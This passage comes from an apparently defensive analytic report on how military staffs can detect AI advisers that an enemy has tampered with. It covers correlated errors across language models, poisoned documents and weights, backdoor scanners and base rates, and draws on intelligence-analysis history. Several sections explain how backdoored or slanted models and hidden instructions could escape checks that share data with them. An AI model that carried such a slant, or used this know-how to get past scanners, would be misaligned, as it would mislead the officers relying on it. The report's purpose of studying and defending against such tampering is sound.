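The figure of 2 per cent is an average, and an enemy has no reason to spread his effort evenly. Suppose a staff asks 1,000 questions in a month, of which 50 concern where the enemy will attack. If he poisons the source for 20 questions, all among those 50, the advisers will fail together on at least 40 per cent of the questions that matter most, though their record over the whole month will still look good.

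### How often language models make the same mistakes

Researchers have tried to measure how independent language models are, mostly by looking at questions that several models get wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third by chance. In a set of 349 models, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

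Some wrong options are more tempting than others and may fool people too, so comparing the models' shared errors with random choice makes the overlap look more unusual than it is. The overlap still limits what a second model's opinion can add. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of the questions right, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

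On 98.4 per cent of those questions, however, at least one model had the right answer. So on about 14 questions in 100, the vote was wrong although at least one model was right. A vote discards this disagreement, but staff looking for deception could treat it as a reason to examine the evidence. With 15 advisers, though, at least one would probably disagree on many questions where the majority was right.

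Different models' estimates and forecasts also overlap. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to give probabilities for 568 events whose outcomes were known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Spiro puts the usual correlation among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

By a standard formula, *n* advisers whose errors all have correlation *r* with one another are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent advisers. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, while three human forecasters with a correlation of 0.2 would be equivalent to about 2.1. In experiments with small models estimating unknown quantities, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.591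 between different models, which makes 30 answers equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones.

The forecasting figure probably overstates how many faults the three models share. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Two careful forecasters who both give 60 per cent to an event that does not happen therefore make the same error, though neither reasoned badly. The human range comes from other research on other questions, and the three models are two years old. The result still matters to a staff because a shared error harms its work whatever the cause.

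In a more recent study of how often every adviser fails at once, Chen tested 67 models from 21 developers, including leading models of mid-2026, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems (5.2 per cent), more than twice the rate that the correlations between pairs of models would predict. A buyer who checks only how often two models err together can therefore underestimate how often a whole group will err together. Some of the 17 shared failures may come from errors in the answer key or the grading, since a wrong key makes every model look wrong.

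The question format also mattered. Among 130 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, Chen found none that every model failed. Among 79 such questions asked without answer options, there were ten that every model failed. Officers rarely have a list of answers to choose from, so the free-response result is probably closer to their situation.

### Why the errors coincide

Developers train their models on much of the same public text. They also train some models on the output of others, a practice called distillation, or adapt them from the same published model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a 2026 paper on using AI to build and test software, adds that developers measure their products against common test suites. For these reasons, the paper treats the fact that models come from different companies as only weak evidence that they are independent. It also notes that poisoned public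 text could reach every model in a group drawn from different companies.

Kim and colleagues found that two models agreed more in their errors if they came from the same company or shared a basic design. The errors of accurate models were also more alike than those of weak models, even after the researchers controlled for company and design. A headquarters that buys the best model from each of three companies may therefore get advisers that are less independent than three mediocre ones. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no announced connection between the two.

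Checking with a model from a different company helps a little. On a mixed set of tests, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models from the same company and 0.46 between models from different companies. Asking the same model again helps least. Repeated answers from one model had a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 for different models of similar quality. Combining answers from three different models gave about 2.7 percentage points more correct answers than combining three answers from the best model.

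Deliberately choosing a diverse group of models has had modest results. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared the 200 most diverse groups with others of similar ability. Models in the diverse groups gave the same wrong answer slightly less often, but the difference could have been due to chance. A software example cited in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* is more encouraging. Taking a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131.

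All these studies measure unintentional errors, not how likely an enemy is to corrupt two models at once. Even if two companies' models make similar errors, tampering with the weights of one does not affect the other unless one developer trains on the other's output.

### What each check shares with the adviser

A staff that suspects its AI adviser could ask a second model, give the same model different documents, use a method without AI, have someone work through the problem without seeing the advice, or observe the situation directly. Each option shares something with the adviser, and an enemy who has corrupted the shared part can distort both the advice and the check.

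| Check | What it shares with the adviser | What it could expose | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model, same documents | Documents, much of the training text | Tampering with the first model | Planted documents, poisoned public text |
| Same model, other documents | Weights, training, developer | Planted documents, hidden instructions | Backdoors, a slant in the model |
| Method without AI | Figures and records | Tampering with the model, hidden instructions | False figures |
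| Person who has not seen the advice | Documents, training and expectations common to the staff | Tampering with the model | Planted documents, falsehoods that everyone expects |
| Direct observation | Little, unless the enemy stages the scene | False statements about what is there | Intentions, a biased choice among true facts |

A staff can get an answer from a second model within seconds, but the best choice of model depends on what the staff is checking. A model that makes different errors from the first is more useful for checking whether advice is true. A clean copy of the first model, or a close relative, may be better for detecting tampering, because most ordinary disagreements disappear and the effects of tampering are easier to see. A close relative is a poor check on whether the advice is true because it tends to make the same errors as the first model.

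The staff should also ask the second model for its own answer before showing it the first model's answer. Models that grade other models' work have a related weakness. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too. It often overrated models from its own company the most.

Staff can respond to retrieval poisoning by giving the same model other documents, but those documents need separate origins. Ten web pages that copy one press release will repeat whatever is wrong with it. But if the fault is in the model's weights, its answers may stay slanted whichever documents the staff supplies.

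A short program that ranks requests by how many days of supply each unit has left could serve as a check without AI on the logistics tool that delays air-defence missiles and parts. It has no weights for an enemy to alter and cannot follow an instruction hidden in a supplier's document. But if the tool and the program read the same outdated table of missile consumption, they will recommend the same delays. The program's recommendations would also differ fairly often from those of a sound tool, because the program doesn't account for roads or drivers.

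A person can take account of those things but needs far more time. Suppose an officer decides ten requests a week himself before looking at the tool's answers, and the altered tool wrongly delays six of the 40 requests for missiles and parts. If he picks his ten at random from all 1,000 requests, he has about a 6 per cent chance of including one of the six. If he picks them from the 40, his chance is about 85 per cent. He should therefore concentrate on the subjects an enemy would most want to influence. A single disagreement may only mean that he and the tool weighed the request differently.

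A person checking the tool against their own judgment must write down their decision before seeing the tool's answer, because otherwise they may only be judging whether that answer seems reasonable. Even then, they may share some of the tool's biases. Before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters on the site that Spiro studied tended to err on the same kinds of subject as the models do now. Spiro infers that the models inherited human biases from their training text. The correlation was 0.87, but it is weak evidence because it comes from only five subject categories. The human forecasts were also much more accurate overall than the models'.

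Spiro also looked for signs that forecasters had started copying the models after ChatGPT's release and found none beyond what new information would explain. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect, and its forecasters were experienced. Officers who have used one tool every day for a year may be less independent of it.

Direct observation has the least in common with the adviser. An officer can telephone an air-defence battery and have somebody count its missiles, and an enemy who has altered only the software cannot change the count. But the observation has to test the right claim. The tool justifies each delay with a true reason, such as a damaged bridge. An officer who drives to the bridge will find it damaged and may conclude that the tool can be trusted, much as confirmation of Curveball's locations made his story more convincing. He would need to find out which other shipments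 the tool had sent over the bridge while it was damaged.

A staff could check an answer by changing both the model and the documents at once. This makes a problem more likely to be noticed, because fewer faults can affect both answers. If the answers differ, however, the staff will not know whether the cause was the model, the documents or a legitimate difference in judgement. It can then change one thing at a time to find out.

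### Whether more reports help

Heuer doubts that collecting more information will do much to protect analysts from deception. He cites research in which extra information made people much more confident in their judgements but generally no more accurate. They interpreted it in light of what they already thought and so took it as confirmation. In his view, better satellites and sensors had helped American intelligence answer narrow questions but had done little to improve its estimates of what other governments intended.

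Agreement between sources makes people more confident, even when there is very little evidence. Two or three heads in a row reveal almost nothing about whether a coin is fair, but people readily draw firm conclusions from samples of that size. Heuer thinks analysts do the same when they have a few consistent reports about, say, the political attitudes of Soviet officers. Three AI advisers that agree may produce the same kind of small, consistent sample.

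People also tend to treat a fairly reliable report as if it were certain. Suppose a conclusion depends on three independent reports, each with an 80 per cent chance of being true. The chance that all three are true is only about 51 per cent, but an analyst who has accepted each in turn may hardly doubt the conclusion. If the reports come from one source, this calculation doesn't apply, because they may all be true or false together.

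An experiment gives some reason to think that independent reports can still help. In *Deception in evidential reasoning*, Pilditch, Fries and Lagnado (2019) asked 180 people in Britain to judge whether a suspect was a hired killer. Participants learned there was a 10 per cent chance that he was, and a 10 per cent chance that two police inspectors on the case were secretly working for the mob. Honest inspectors would be right 95 per cent of the time, and corrupt ones would know the truth and always lie.

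If both inspectors say that the suspect is the killer, Bayes' rule raises the chance that they are corrupt from 10 to about 52 per cent, because honest inspectors would seldom report something so unlikely. If both say that he is not, the chance falls to about 1.3 per cent. Only a tenth of the participants who were told that he was not the killer realised that corruption had become less likely. When the inspectors contradicted each other, they could not both be perfect liars, but participants still put the chance of corruption at 25 per cent on average.

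The researchers then added a report from an independent forensic expert. The share of participants who correctly said whether corruption had become more or less likely rose from between 3 and 30 per cent, depending on the group, to between 56 and 77 per cent. A later eyewitness report changed these results little. In most groups, the participants' numerical estimates remained inaccurate, so they had still not learned how far to change their minds.

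Some of the improvement may have come from the questions getting easier. Trusting the inspectors more when an expert agrees with them is fairly natural, while judging them on their own reports requires thinking about base rates. The participants were also members of the public rather than analysts, and they spent about nine minutes on the task.

The two sets of findings are compatible, because Heuer allows that new information can improve a judgement when it distinguishes well between the possible explanations. The forensic expert's report did this, since a corrupt inspector could not have influenced it. Adding a fourth language model that reads the same documents usually won't help distinguish between the explanations. Pilditch and colleagues told their participants that the sources reported independently, but a staff has to establish this by finding out where each source gets its information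 and who could have altered it on the way.

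## Base rates and false alarms

Even an accurate and fully independent check can mislead a staff if manipulation is rare. Suppose adversaries have tampered with one AI model in every 1,000, and a scanner flags 95 per cent of tampered models and 2 per cent of clean ones. If the scanner flags the model behind a ministry's adviser, the chance that somebody has tampered with it is only about 4.5 per cent, though many officials would conclude that tampering was almost certain.

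Suppose 100 out of 100,000 models are manipulated and a scanner flags 95 of those 100. It also flags 2 per cent of the 99,900 clean models, or 1,998. So only 95 of the 2,093 flagged models are manipulated. A flag is strong evidence of manipulation, with a likelihood ratio of 47.5, but the prior odds are only 1 to 999.

Even if the scanner caught all 100 manipulated models, a model that set off an alarm would have only a 4.8 per cent chance of being manipulated. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2 to 0.2 per cent instead would raise that chance to 32 per cent. As a rough rule, an alarm is more likely to be true than false only if the false-alarm rate is lower than the base rate. The test of Microsoft's backdoor scanner used 13 clean models, but a developer would have to scan about 3,000 without a false alarm to be 95 per cent confident that a scanner's false-alarm rate was below one in 1,000.

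Twitchell and Fuller (2019), in *Advancing the Assessment of Automated Deception Detection Systems*, point out that many papers compare automated lie detectors with each other without considering base rates or costs. They show that this makes the systems look more accurate and useful than they are, especially where few people intend to deceive.

A second scanner of the same quality helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. It would flag about 90 of the 95 manipulated models and only 40 of the 1,998 clean ones, so a model that both scanners flagged would have a 69 per cent chance of being manipulated. A third independent alarm would raise this to 99 per cent. But if both scanners react to the same harmless quirks, so that the second flags half of the clean models that the first flagged, a model that both flagged would have only about an 8 per cent chance of being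 manipulated.

A clean result is more informative in this example. Only five of the 97,907 models that pass the first scan are manipulated, or about one in 20,000. This figure assumes that the scanner catches 95 per cent of the kinds of manipulation that adversaries use. The scanner that missed all 18 models with a built-in slant would have falsely reassured their owners.

### Screening employees for spies

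American agencies have long faced this problem with the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviews the evidence and calculates what would happen if an agency tested 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, using a test more accurate than the research supports.

| Setting of the test | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Chance that someone who fails is a spy |
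|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Strict | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% |

The sensitive setting catches six more spies than the strict one but puts 1,559 more loyal employees under suspicion, or about 260 for each extra spy. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a spy does and what it costs to investigate a loyal employee. The strict setting classifies more than 99.5 per cent of employees correctly, but a test that passed everybody would also do that.

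Real screening would probably be less accurate than the committee's estimate, which came from 57 studies of specific incidents, most of them mock crimes. Someone who has taken part in a mock theft knows what he is lying about, but someone asked whether he has ever revealed secrets may not be sure what counts. Spies may also learn to control their responses.

The National Research Council committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. If agencies used it at all, a failed test should lead only to further investigation, not to action against the employee. Doctors sometimes screen for fairly rare diseases with imperfect tests, but they usually have a more accurate test for patients who screen positive. The committee knew of no such second test for spies.

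Investigators of AI models are somewhat better placed, because after an alarm they can search the fine-tuning examples, check who changed the model's files, or compare the model's answers with those of an earlier copy. A scan whose alarms are right about one time in 22 may therefore be worth running if the ministry can carry out 21 fruitless investigations for each useful one. Regular scans might also deter a contractor from tampering, much as the committee thought polygraph tests might deter spies. But the committee warned that officials who overrate a test may relax their other precautions, and a ministry might do the same after a clean scan.

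### Professionals who seldom meet fraud

Stech and Elsässer argue that people reason well enough about events they often experience, but that the same mental habits lead them to reason poorly about rare events such as deception. Auditors are a good group for studying this because they examine accounts for a living but seldom come across a major fraud.

*Detecting Deception* (Johnson, Grazioli and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment in which 24 partners in international accounting firms each reviewed four cases about real companies. All four companies had committed fraud, though the partners did not know this. Many partners missed the manipulations, but a few caught them consistently.

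The researchers attribute those few partners' success to a habit people learn from dealing with deception in everyday life. When figures did not fit together, these partners asked what the company's managers wanted and what they could have done to the accounts to get it. For example, if a company's stock of unsold goods grows in value while its sales fall, an auditor might attribute this to weak demand. An auditor who remembers that the managers need a loan will also ask whether they have overstated the stock's value. Partners who missed the frauds had gaps or errors in the accounting knowledge they needed to apply this habit.

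Johnson and colleagues built a computer model that reasoned in this way, and it detected the frauds. When they gave it each auditor's errors, it reproduced 84 of the 96 results. This is weaker support than it appears, because the errors came from the same auditors whose results the model reproduced.

In a related experiment, reported in *Errors in Detecting Financial Deception*, Grazioli (1998) asked 18 loan officers from a large American bank to think aloud while each assessed a company that wanted to borrow $5 million. The officers had an average of 15 years' experience in finance. All the companies had misstated their accounts to look more profitable, but only four officers realised it. Six thought the company was a sound borrower, and eight thought it was in ordinary economic trouble.

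The officers overlooked or quickly dismissed half of the manipulated figures. Those who caught the deception considered manipulation as a possible explanation much more often than the others, failing to do so at 18 per cent of the opportunities compared with 91 per cent. They were not significantly better at noticing the manipulated figures. No officer in the experiment suspected a particular manipulation and then wrongly dropped the idea.

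Both experiments used only dishonest companies, so they cannot show how often the successful participants would have accused an honest one. An auditor who called every set of accounts fraudulent would have scored perfectly. This matters because asking what a deceiver might want can also lead a suspicious person to see deception where there is none.

*Improving Experienced Auditors’ Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives* describes an experiment in which experienced auditors judged what chief executives of fraudulent and honest companies had said in calls with investors. The auditors were less accurate about the fraudulent companies. Other auditors were told that signs of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of saying what one knows to be untrue, can help reveal deception. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau, this instruction raised accuracy in spotting fraud from 43 to 70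 per cent. The specific cue seems to have helped, but if fraud were rare and the auditors also suspected one honest company in ten, most of their suspicions would still be false alarms.

### Knowing a base rate and using it

People may know that something is rare and still fail to take this into account, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. *Exploiting Base Rate Neglect to Disrupt and Distract Cyber Attackers* (Bhat, Gutzwiller and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in 33 skilled hackers, including professionals whom companies pay to test their defences. The hackers had to break into a simulated company network and steal certain files.

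One server on the network was fully up to date except for a very old program with a known weakness. This combination is so unusual that a hacker should suspect a trap. The server was in both versions of the exercise, but in one version the researchers added about 20 files that resembled those the hackers wanted. The median number of times a hacker interacted with the server was 40 without these files and 104 with them.

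In a later survey, 23 of the participants estimated how many of 1,000 up-to-date Windows servers would run various programs. Their median answers for the two outdated programs in the exercise were 20 and 50. Most of them therefore seem to have known the programs were rare, but had not treated this as a reason to avoid them.

The bait did not reduce the share of real target files that the hackers stole, and their scores on a standard questionnaire about base-rate neglect did not predict who would pursue the bait. Only one version contained the bait, so the hackers may have spent longer on the server simply because it had more to interest them, as Bhat and colleagues acknowledge. A hacker also has little to lose by trying an odd server in an exercise. The participants were attackers, so the result is only indirect evidence about people who defend a headquarters, but it suggests that telling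 officers the base rate may not be enough.

How officers receive the numbers may matter more. *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors' Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode* (Eilifsen, 2017) cites earlier work in which auditors judged fraud risk better when they saw counts of cases instead of probabilities. A scanner could apply this by stating with each alarm that about 95 of every 2,093 models that set it off are manipulated.

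### Mistaking the truth for a trick

Whaley's study of strategic surprise includes ten cases in which detailed military plans reached the enemy before an attack. Heuer reports that five of these plans were fabricated and five were genuine. The recipients believed all five fabricated plans and rejected four of the five genuine ones. They judged only one of the ten plans correctly, and would have judged five correctly if they had either believed or rejected all of them.

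Ten cases is a small sample, and it probably makes the recipients look worse than they were, because Whaley looked for deception mainly where there had been surprise. Defenders who obtained a genuine plan and believed it would often have been ready for the attack, and without surprise, their cases might never have entered the collection.

Recipients might also do worse than chance, because a deceiver writes a false plan to fit what they expect, whereas a real plan may aim at a place or time they think unlikely. A recipient who judges plans by plausibility will tend to accept the fabrications and reject the real plans.

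Suspicion can also lead a government to misread an offer of peace. In November 1977 President Sadat of Egypt announced that he was willing to go to Jerusalem. Israeli military intelligence judged that this was most likely a deception to hide preparations for an attack. The judgement was understandable, because Egypt had launched a surprise attack on Israel only four years earlier and no Arab leader had ever made such a visit. Sadat came, and the two countries signed a peace treaty in 1979. The error did little lasting harm because the Israeli government received him anyway. It could have accepted the visit while watching the border in case of a trick.

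Heuer thinks that analysts may often see deception where there is none, and that historians have paid less attention to these errors than to successful deceptions. He gives several reasons for the errors. Famous deceptions are easier to remember than the many enemy operations that involved none. Deception also offers a tidy explanation for events that were caused by blunders, disobeyed orders or chance. Intelligence officers may gain a reputation for shrewdness by detecting it, and people find it satisfying to think of their enemies as devious.

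Other pressures discourage analysts from suspecting deception. An analyst who takes deception seriously has to doubt much of his evidence, and may be left with nothing useful to tell a minister who wants an answer. Heuer saw no objective way to measure whether American analysts were too suspicious or too trusting.

### Nosenko and Angleton

The CIA's treatment of Yuri Nosenko shows how hard it can be to abandon a suspicion. Nosenko, a KGB officer, first contacted the CIA in Geneva in 1962 and defected in early 1964. He said the KGB had not recruited Lee Harvey Oswald, who had lived in the Soviet Union before he killed President Kennedy. An earlier defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, had warned that the KGB would send false defectors to discredit him. James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence, believed Golitsyn, and he and other officers concluded that Nosenko was a plant.

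The CIA confined Nosenko for more than three years, much of that time in harsh conditions, but he never confessed to being a plant. After further reviews the agency accepted him as genuine and hired him as a consultant, though some of the officers involved still thought he was a plant. The dispute divided the CIA for years, and some of its own officers and other Soviet sources also came under suspicion.

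The CIA had some good reasons to doubt Nosenko, since he had exaggerated his rank and parts of his story were wrong or inconsistent. But Heuer uses the case to illustrate that almost any evidence can fit a theory of deception once somebody has assumed it. CIA officers treated Nosenko's false information as lies told for the KGB and his true information as something the KGB had sacrificed to make him credible, so neither could change their opinion.

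Under Bayes' rule, if one test result strengthens a suspicion, the opposite result must weaken it, though perhaps only slightly. Suppose that a genuine defector would give accurate information 80 per cent of the time and a false defector would do so 60 per cent of the time. Accurate information then multiplies the odds that the defector is false by 0.75, while inaccurate information doubles them. An investigator can guard against Angleton's mistake by writing down, before each test, which result would count in the suspect's favour.

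CIA polygraph examiners judged that Nosenko was lying in 1964 and 1966 but truthful in 1968. The National Research Council later cited evidence that truthful people may react as liars do when those around them believe they are guilty. An AI model has no fear of being thought guilty, but investigators who have already decided that it is hostile may still read its ordinary mistakes as attempts to mislead them.

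### Why alertness can backfire

Staying alert to deception may give a staff only limited protection. Heuer compares it with watching a magician, who uses the audience's alertness to control where they look. He accepts that some alertness helps, because an analyst who has never considered deception may find overlooked evidence once he does. Beyond that point, alertness may only make the analyst distrust all his evidence, which forces him to rely more on what he already believed.

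A warning about deception can also make a commander discard the wrong evidence. Suppose he expects an attack in the north and has ten reports about where the enemy is gathering. Seven point north, because the enemy has staged a build-up there, and three point south, where the attack will really come. At first he thinks the north more likely but keeps some reserves in the south. His staff then warn him, correctly, that some of the reports may be false. He looks for those that seem out of place, discards the three that point south, and becomes certain that the attack will come in the north.

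Officers who hear that an enemy may have manipulated their AI adviser could doubt only the advice that surprises them. A staff can reduce this risk by choosing which recommendations to check before anyone has seen them. The checks would then cover welcome advice as often as unwelcome advice.

### After several false alerts

Heuer notes that officers in a warning centre tend to overestimate the chance of whatever they are watching for, so it is hard for a deceiver to persuade them that nothing is happening. The deceiver can instead provoke them into raising several false alarms, so that commanders pay less attention when they warn of a real attack.

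Historical data seem to support the idea that false alerts make targets less responsive. In one set of past cases, attackers achieved surprise 92 per cent of the time when the target had already had false alerts, and 67 per cent of the time when it had not.

But the difference could have other causes. Attackers who provoke false alerts probably use other kinds of deception too. In the larger set of cases described earlier, surprise followed in 94 per cent of engagements with deception and about a third of those without. If those rates applied here, the same gap would arise even if the false alerts had no effect, provided that 97 per cent of the attackers in the first group and 56 per cent in the second had used deception. Hindsight may also have affected how historians classified the cases.

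Some apparent false alarms were correct when they were sent. Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe in the winter of 1939 to 1940, so an agent's accurate warning could look false a week later. A staff that scored such a warning as an error would learn to distrust a good source.

The data do not determine how many alerts a staff should issue. Heuer discusses Abraham Ben-Zvi's study of five surprise attacks, including Pearl Harbor and the Arab attack on Israel in 1973. In every case, officials had discounted specific signs of an attack because the signs conflicted with long-held assumptions. Ben-Zvi concluded that analysts should give such signs more weight. Heuer thinks this may be good advice in general, but objects that Ben-Zvi did not examine cases in which officials had rightly dismissed alarming signs as manoeuvres or bluff. Giving more weight to every sign would produce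 more false alarms, and nobody can use five cases that all ended in an attack to estimate how many.

### What base rate applies to AI advisers

Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of manipulated AI advisers, so the figure of one in 1,000 is only an illustration. If the real base rate is different, the chance that an alarm from the same scanner is correct changes a good deal.

| Share of models manipulated | Chance after one alarm | Chance after two independent alarms |
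|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 84% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 32% | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.5% | 69% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 18% |

Even a good count of tampered models might not apply to a particular ministry, because attackers choose their targets. If 10,000 models are in use, 20 of them serve armed forces, and adversaries have tampered with ten, the overall rate is one in 1,000. But if four of those ten are among the 20 military models, the rate is one in five for military models and about one in 1,700 for the others.

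The base rate also depends on whether an officer is asking about a model or about one piece of its advice. The logistics tool delays ten air-defence shipments a week instead of four when an adversary has altered it. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the tool has been altered, the chance that manipulation has wrongly delayed a random request from the week's 1,000 is about six in a million. For a delayed air-defence shipment, the chance that manipulation caused the delay is about one in 670. Both are low, but the second is about 250 times higher, so an officer with little time should start with the delayed air-defence shipments.

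Sharing software makes it more likely that an adversary misleads many headquarters at once. If twelve headquarters used twelve unrelated tools, each with a one in 1,000 chance of manipulation, there would be a 1.2 per cent chance that at least one tool had been manipulated and practically no chance that all twelve had. If they shared one such tool, there would be a 0.1 per cent chance that all twelve headquarters were misled. The average number of affected headquarters is the same in both cases, but a commander could survive bad advice in one headquarters much more easily than in twelve. A false alarm about a shared tool is also more disruptive, because all twelve may stop using it.

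### Three ways to estimate it

A staff could begin by asking who would gain from slanting the advice it receives and who has access to the model, its data or its documents. Motive can be very informative. *Overlooking the Obvious* (Bond, Howard and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which people who knew both a speaker's incentive to lie and how he behaved distinguished lies from truth almost perfectly, but the researchers had designed the incentive to predict lying. In war nearly every enemy has a motive to deceive, so motive alone does little to separate manipulated advisers from sound ones.

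Knowing who has access to a tool can narrow the estimate of how likely it is to have been altered. Suppose officers put the chance that an enemy would try to alter their tool at 50 per cent, the chance that he could then reach it at 5 per cent, and the chance that he would then succeed unnoticed at 20 per cent. Multiplying these gives a 0.5 per cent chance that the tool has been altered, which an alarm from the scanner would raise to 19 per cent. Each figure is a guess, though, and people tend to overrate dangers they can easily imagine. The method is probably more useful for comparing tools. A model that three contractors can alter deserves a higher estimate than one that only two employees can reach, even if neither estimate is exact.

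Records of past incidents include only the manipulations that somebody found and was willing to report, so they are less objective than they seem. Small samples are also weak evidence of how often rare events happen. If investigators examined 50 military AI advisers thoroughly and found no tampering, the true rate could still be as high as 6 per cent. That result would be almost as likely with a base rate of one in 1,000 as with one in 10,000, although those rates would require very different precautions.

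A staff can also test its officers by secretly altering a few of the AI's recommendations and counting how many they catch. The share caught measures how well the officers detect tampering. It does not measure how often enemies tamper, because the staff chose how many cases to plant, but it helps estimate the total number of real cases from those the officers find. If they catch 60 per cent of the planted cases and also find three real ones, there were probably about five real ones in all. That estimate assumes that an enemy's alterations are as easy to find as the staff's own, and a capable enemy's would probably be harder to find.

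None of these methods can produce a precise figure, but a staff may not need one. It can work through a decision with a low and a high estimate, and look for better evidence only if the two lead to different actions.

### How sure to be before acting

How likely manipulation has to be before a staff responds depends on what the response costs and how much harm it would prevent. The staff should act when the chance of manipulation exceeds this threshold:

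threshold = cost of acting if the tool is sound ÷ (that cost + net benefit of acting if the tool is manipulated)

The costs and benefits below are invented, and one unit is worth an hour of an officer's time.

| Response | Cost if the tool is sound | Net benefit if it is manipulated | Act if the chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recheck delays to office supplies | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Recheck delays to air-defence missiles and parts | 1 | 99 | 1% |
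| Switch off the tool in all headquarters, quiet week | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Switch off the tool in all headquarters, air campaign | 2,000 | 3,000 | 40% |

With a base rate of one in 1,000, a single alarm raises the chance of manipulation to 4.5 per cent. That is enough to justify rechecking the delays to missiles and parts, but not switching off the tool. Two independent alarms raise the chance to 69 per cent, which is above every threshold in the table. An officer who could only ignore an alarm or switch off the tool would often make a serious mistake, so it helps to have less disruptive responses available.

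The last two rows show that higher stakes do not always call for a lower threshold. Manipulated advice does more harm during an air campaign than in a quiet week, but so does losing the tool, and in this example the harm from losing it rises faster. A headquarters that had kept an older planning method working would suffer less harm from switching off the tool. If this reduced the harm during the campaign from 2,000 to 500 and left the benefit the same, the threshold would fall from 40 to 14 per cent.

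The table also shows when a better estimate of the base rate would be worth the effort. If the true rate were one in 100, a single alarm would mean a 32 per cent chance of manipulation. The staff should then switch off the tool in a quiet week but keep it running during the campaign. If the rate were one in 10,000, the same alarm would mean a 0.5 per cent chance, too low to justify even the recheck of missiles and parts. After two independent alarms, the staff should switch off the tool during the campaign if the rate is one in 1,000 or higher, but not if it is one in 10,000.

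## Weighing deception against other explanations

Staff who take an alarm seriously still have to work out what caused it. If the logistics tool delays air-defence missiles and parts, the cause could be an enemy or an outdated table of figures. People tend to pick the explanation they think most likely and look for evidence that supports it, which works badly when an adversary has supplied some of the evidence. The best-known alternative is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Heuer developed for intelligence analysts and American and British agencies now teach.

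### The eight steps of ACH

In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer (1999) first has a group of analysts with different outlooks list every reasonable hypothesis. They then list the evidence, including their own assumptions and anything they would expect to see but have not. Next, they draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. They take one item of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis.

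Heuer calls evidence diagnostic when it is more likely under some hypotheses than others. He illustrates this with invented evidence about whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. A public statement by Saddam Hussein is consistent with every hypothesis, because he might say one thing and do another. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are more useful, because they are more likely if Iraq is planning to retaliate. Similarly, a high temperature shows a doctor that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness, because so many illnesses cause it.

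In the fourth step, analysts remove evidence that does not help distinguish between the hypotheses, and reword the hypotheses if necessary. They then work down each hypothesis's column, looking for evidence against it. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it is probably the best, even if another has more in its favour. In the sixth step, they ask how their conclusion would change if the few most important items of evidence were wrong or planted. Finally, they report how likely each hypothesis is and name future events that would change their minds.

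Heuer warns that analysts often dismiss deception because they have seen no evidence of it, although a well-planned deception would leave little evidence that is easy to find. He wants them to keep deception as a possible explanation until they have disproved it, or at least searched systematically and found nothing. The Nosenko case showed that this is safe only if analysts judge deception less likely after every fruitless search.

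### The krypton example

Stech and Elsässer think ACH can make analysts easier to deceive. They argue that it encourages analysts to ask how likely a hypothesis is given the evidence, and that people answering that question tend to forget how often the same evidence turns up when the hypothesis is false. A deceiver can exploit this by staging something that often accompanies an activity.

Suppose sensors detect krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country. Stech and Elsässer describe krypton as a by-product of uranium enrichment, so an analyst might conclude that the country has a nuclear weapons programme. (Krypton is actually a sign of reprocessing spent nuclear fuel, but the reasoning is the same.) However, engineers also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks, and a government without a programme could release some on purpose as a cheap way to deter its neighbours.

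Suppose the analyst initially puts the chance that the country has a programme at 10 per cent, and that sensors would detect krypton 90 per cent of the time if it did. If they would also detect it 60 per cent of the time without a programme, because the country has many pipelines, a detection raises the chance only to about 14 per cent. If they would detect it only 5 per cent of the time without a programme, a detection raises the chance to about 67 per cent.

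Stech and Elsässer therefore add hypotheses involving denial and deception to ACH, and ask how probable each item of evidence is both if a hypothesis is true and if it is false. An analyst can calculate the resulting likelihood ratio even for evidence nobody has observed yet, and so learn which facts a deceiver would have to hide, which he might fake, and which are not worth collecting.

The criticism is slightly unfair to Heuer, who suggests in his third step that analysts could estimate how probable each item of evidence would be under each hypothesis. But he makes this optional and gives no rule for including base rates. Analysts need base rates even to estimate these probabilities, because the chance of finding krypton in a country with no programme depends on how common pipelines and bluffs are.

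### Midway from the Japanese side

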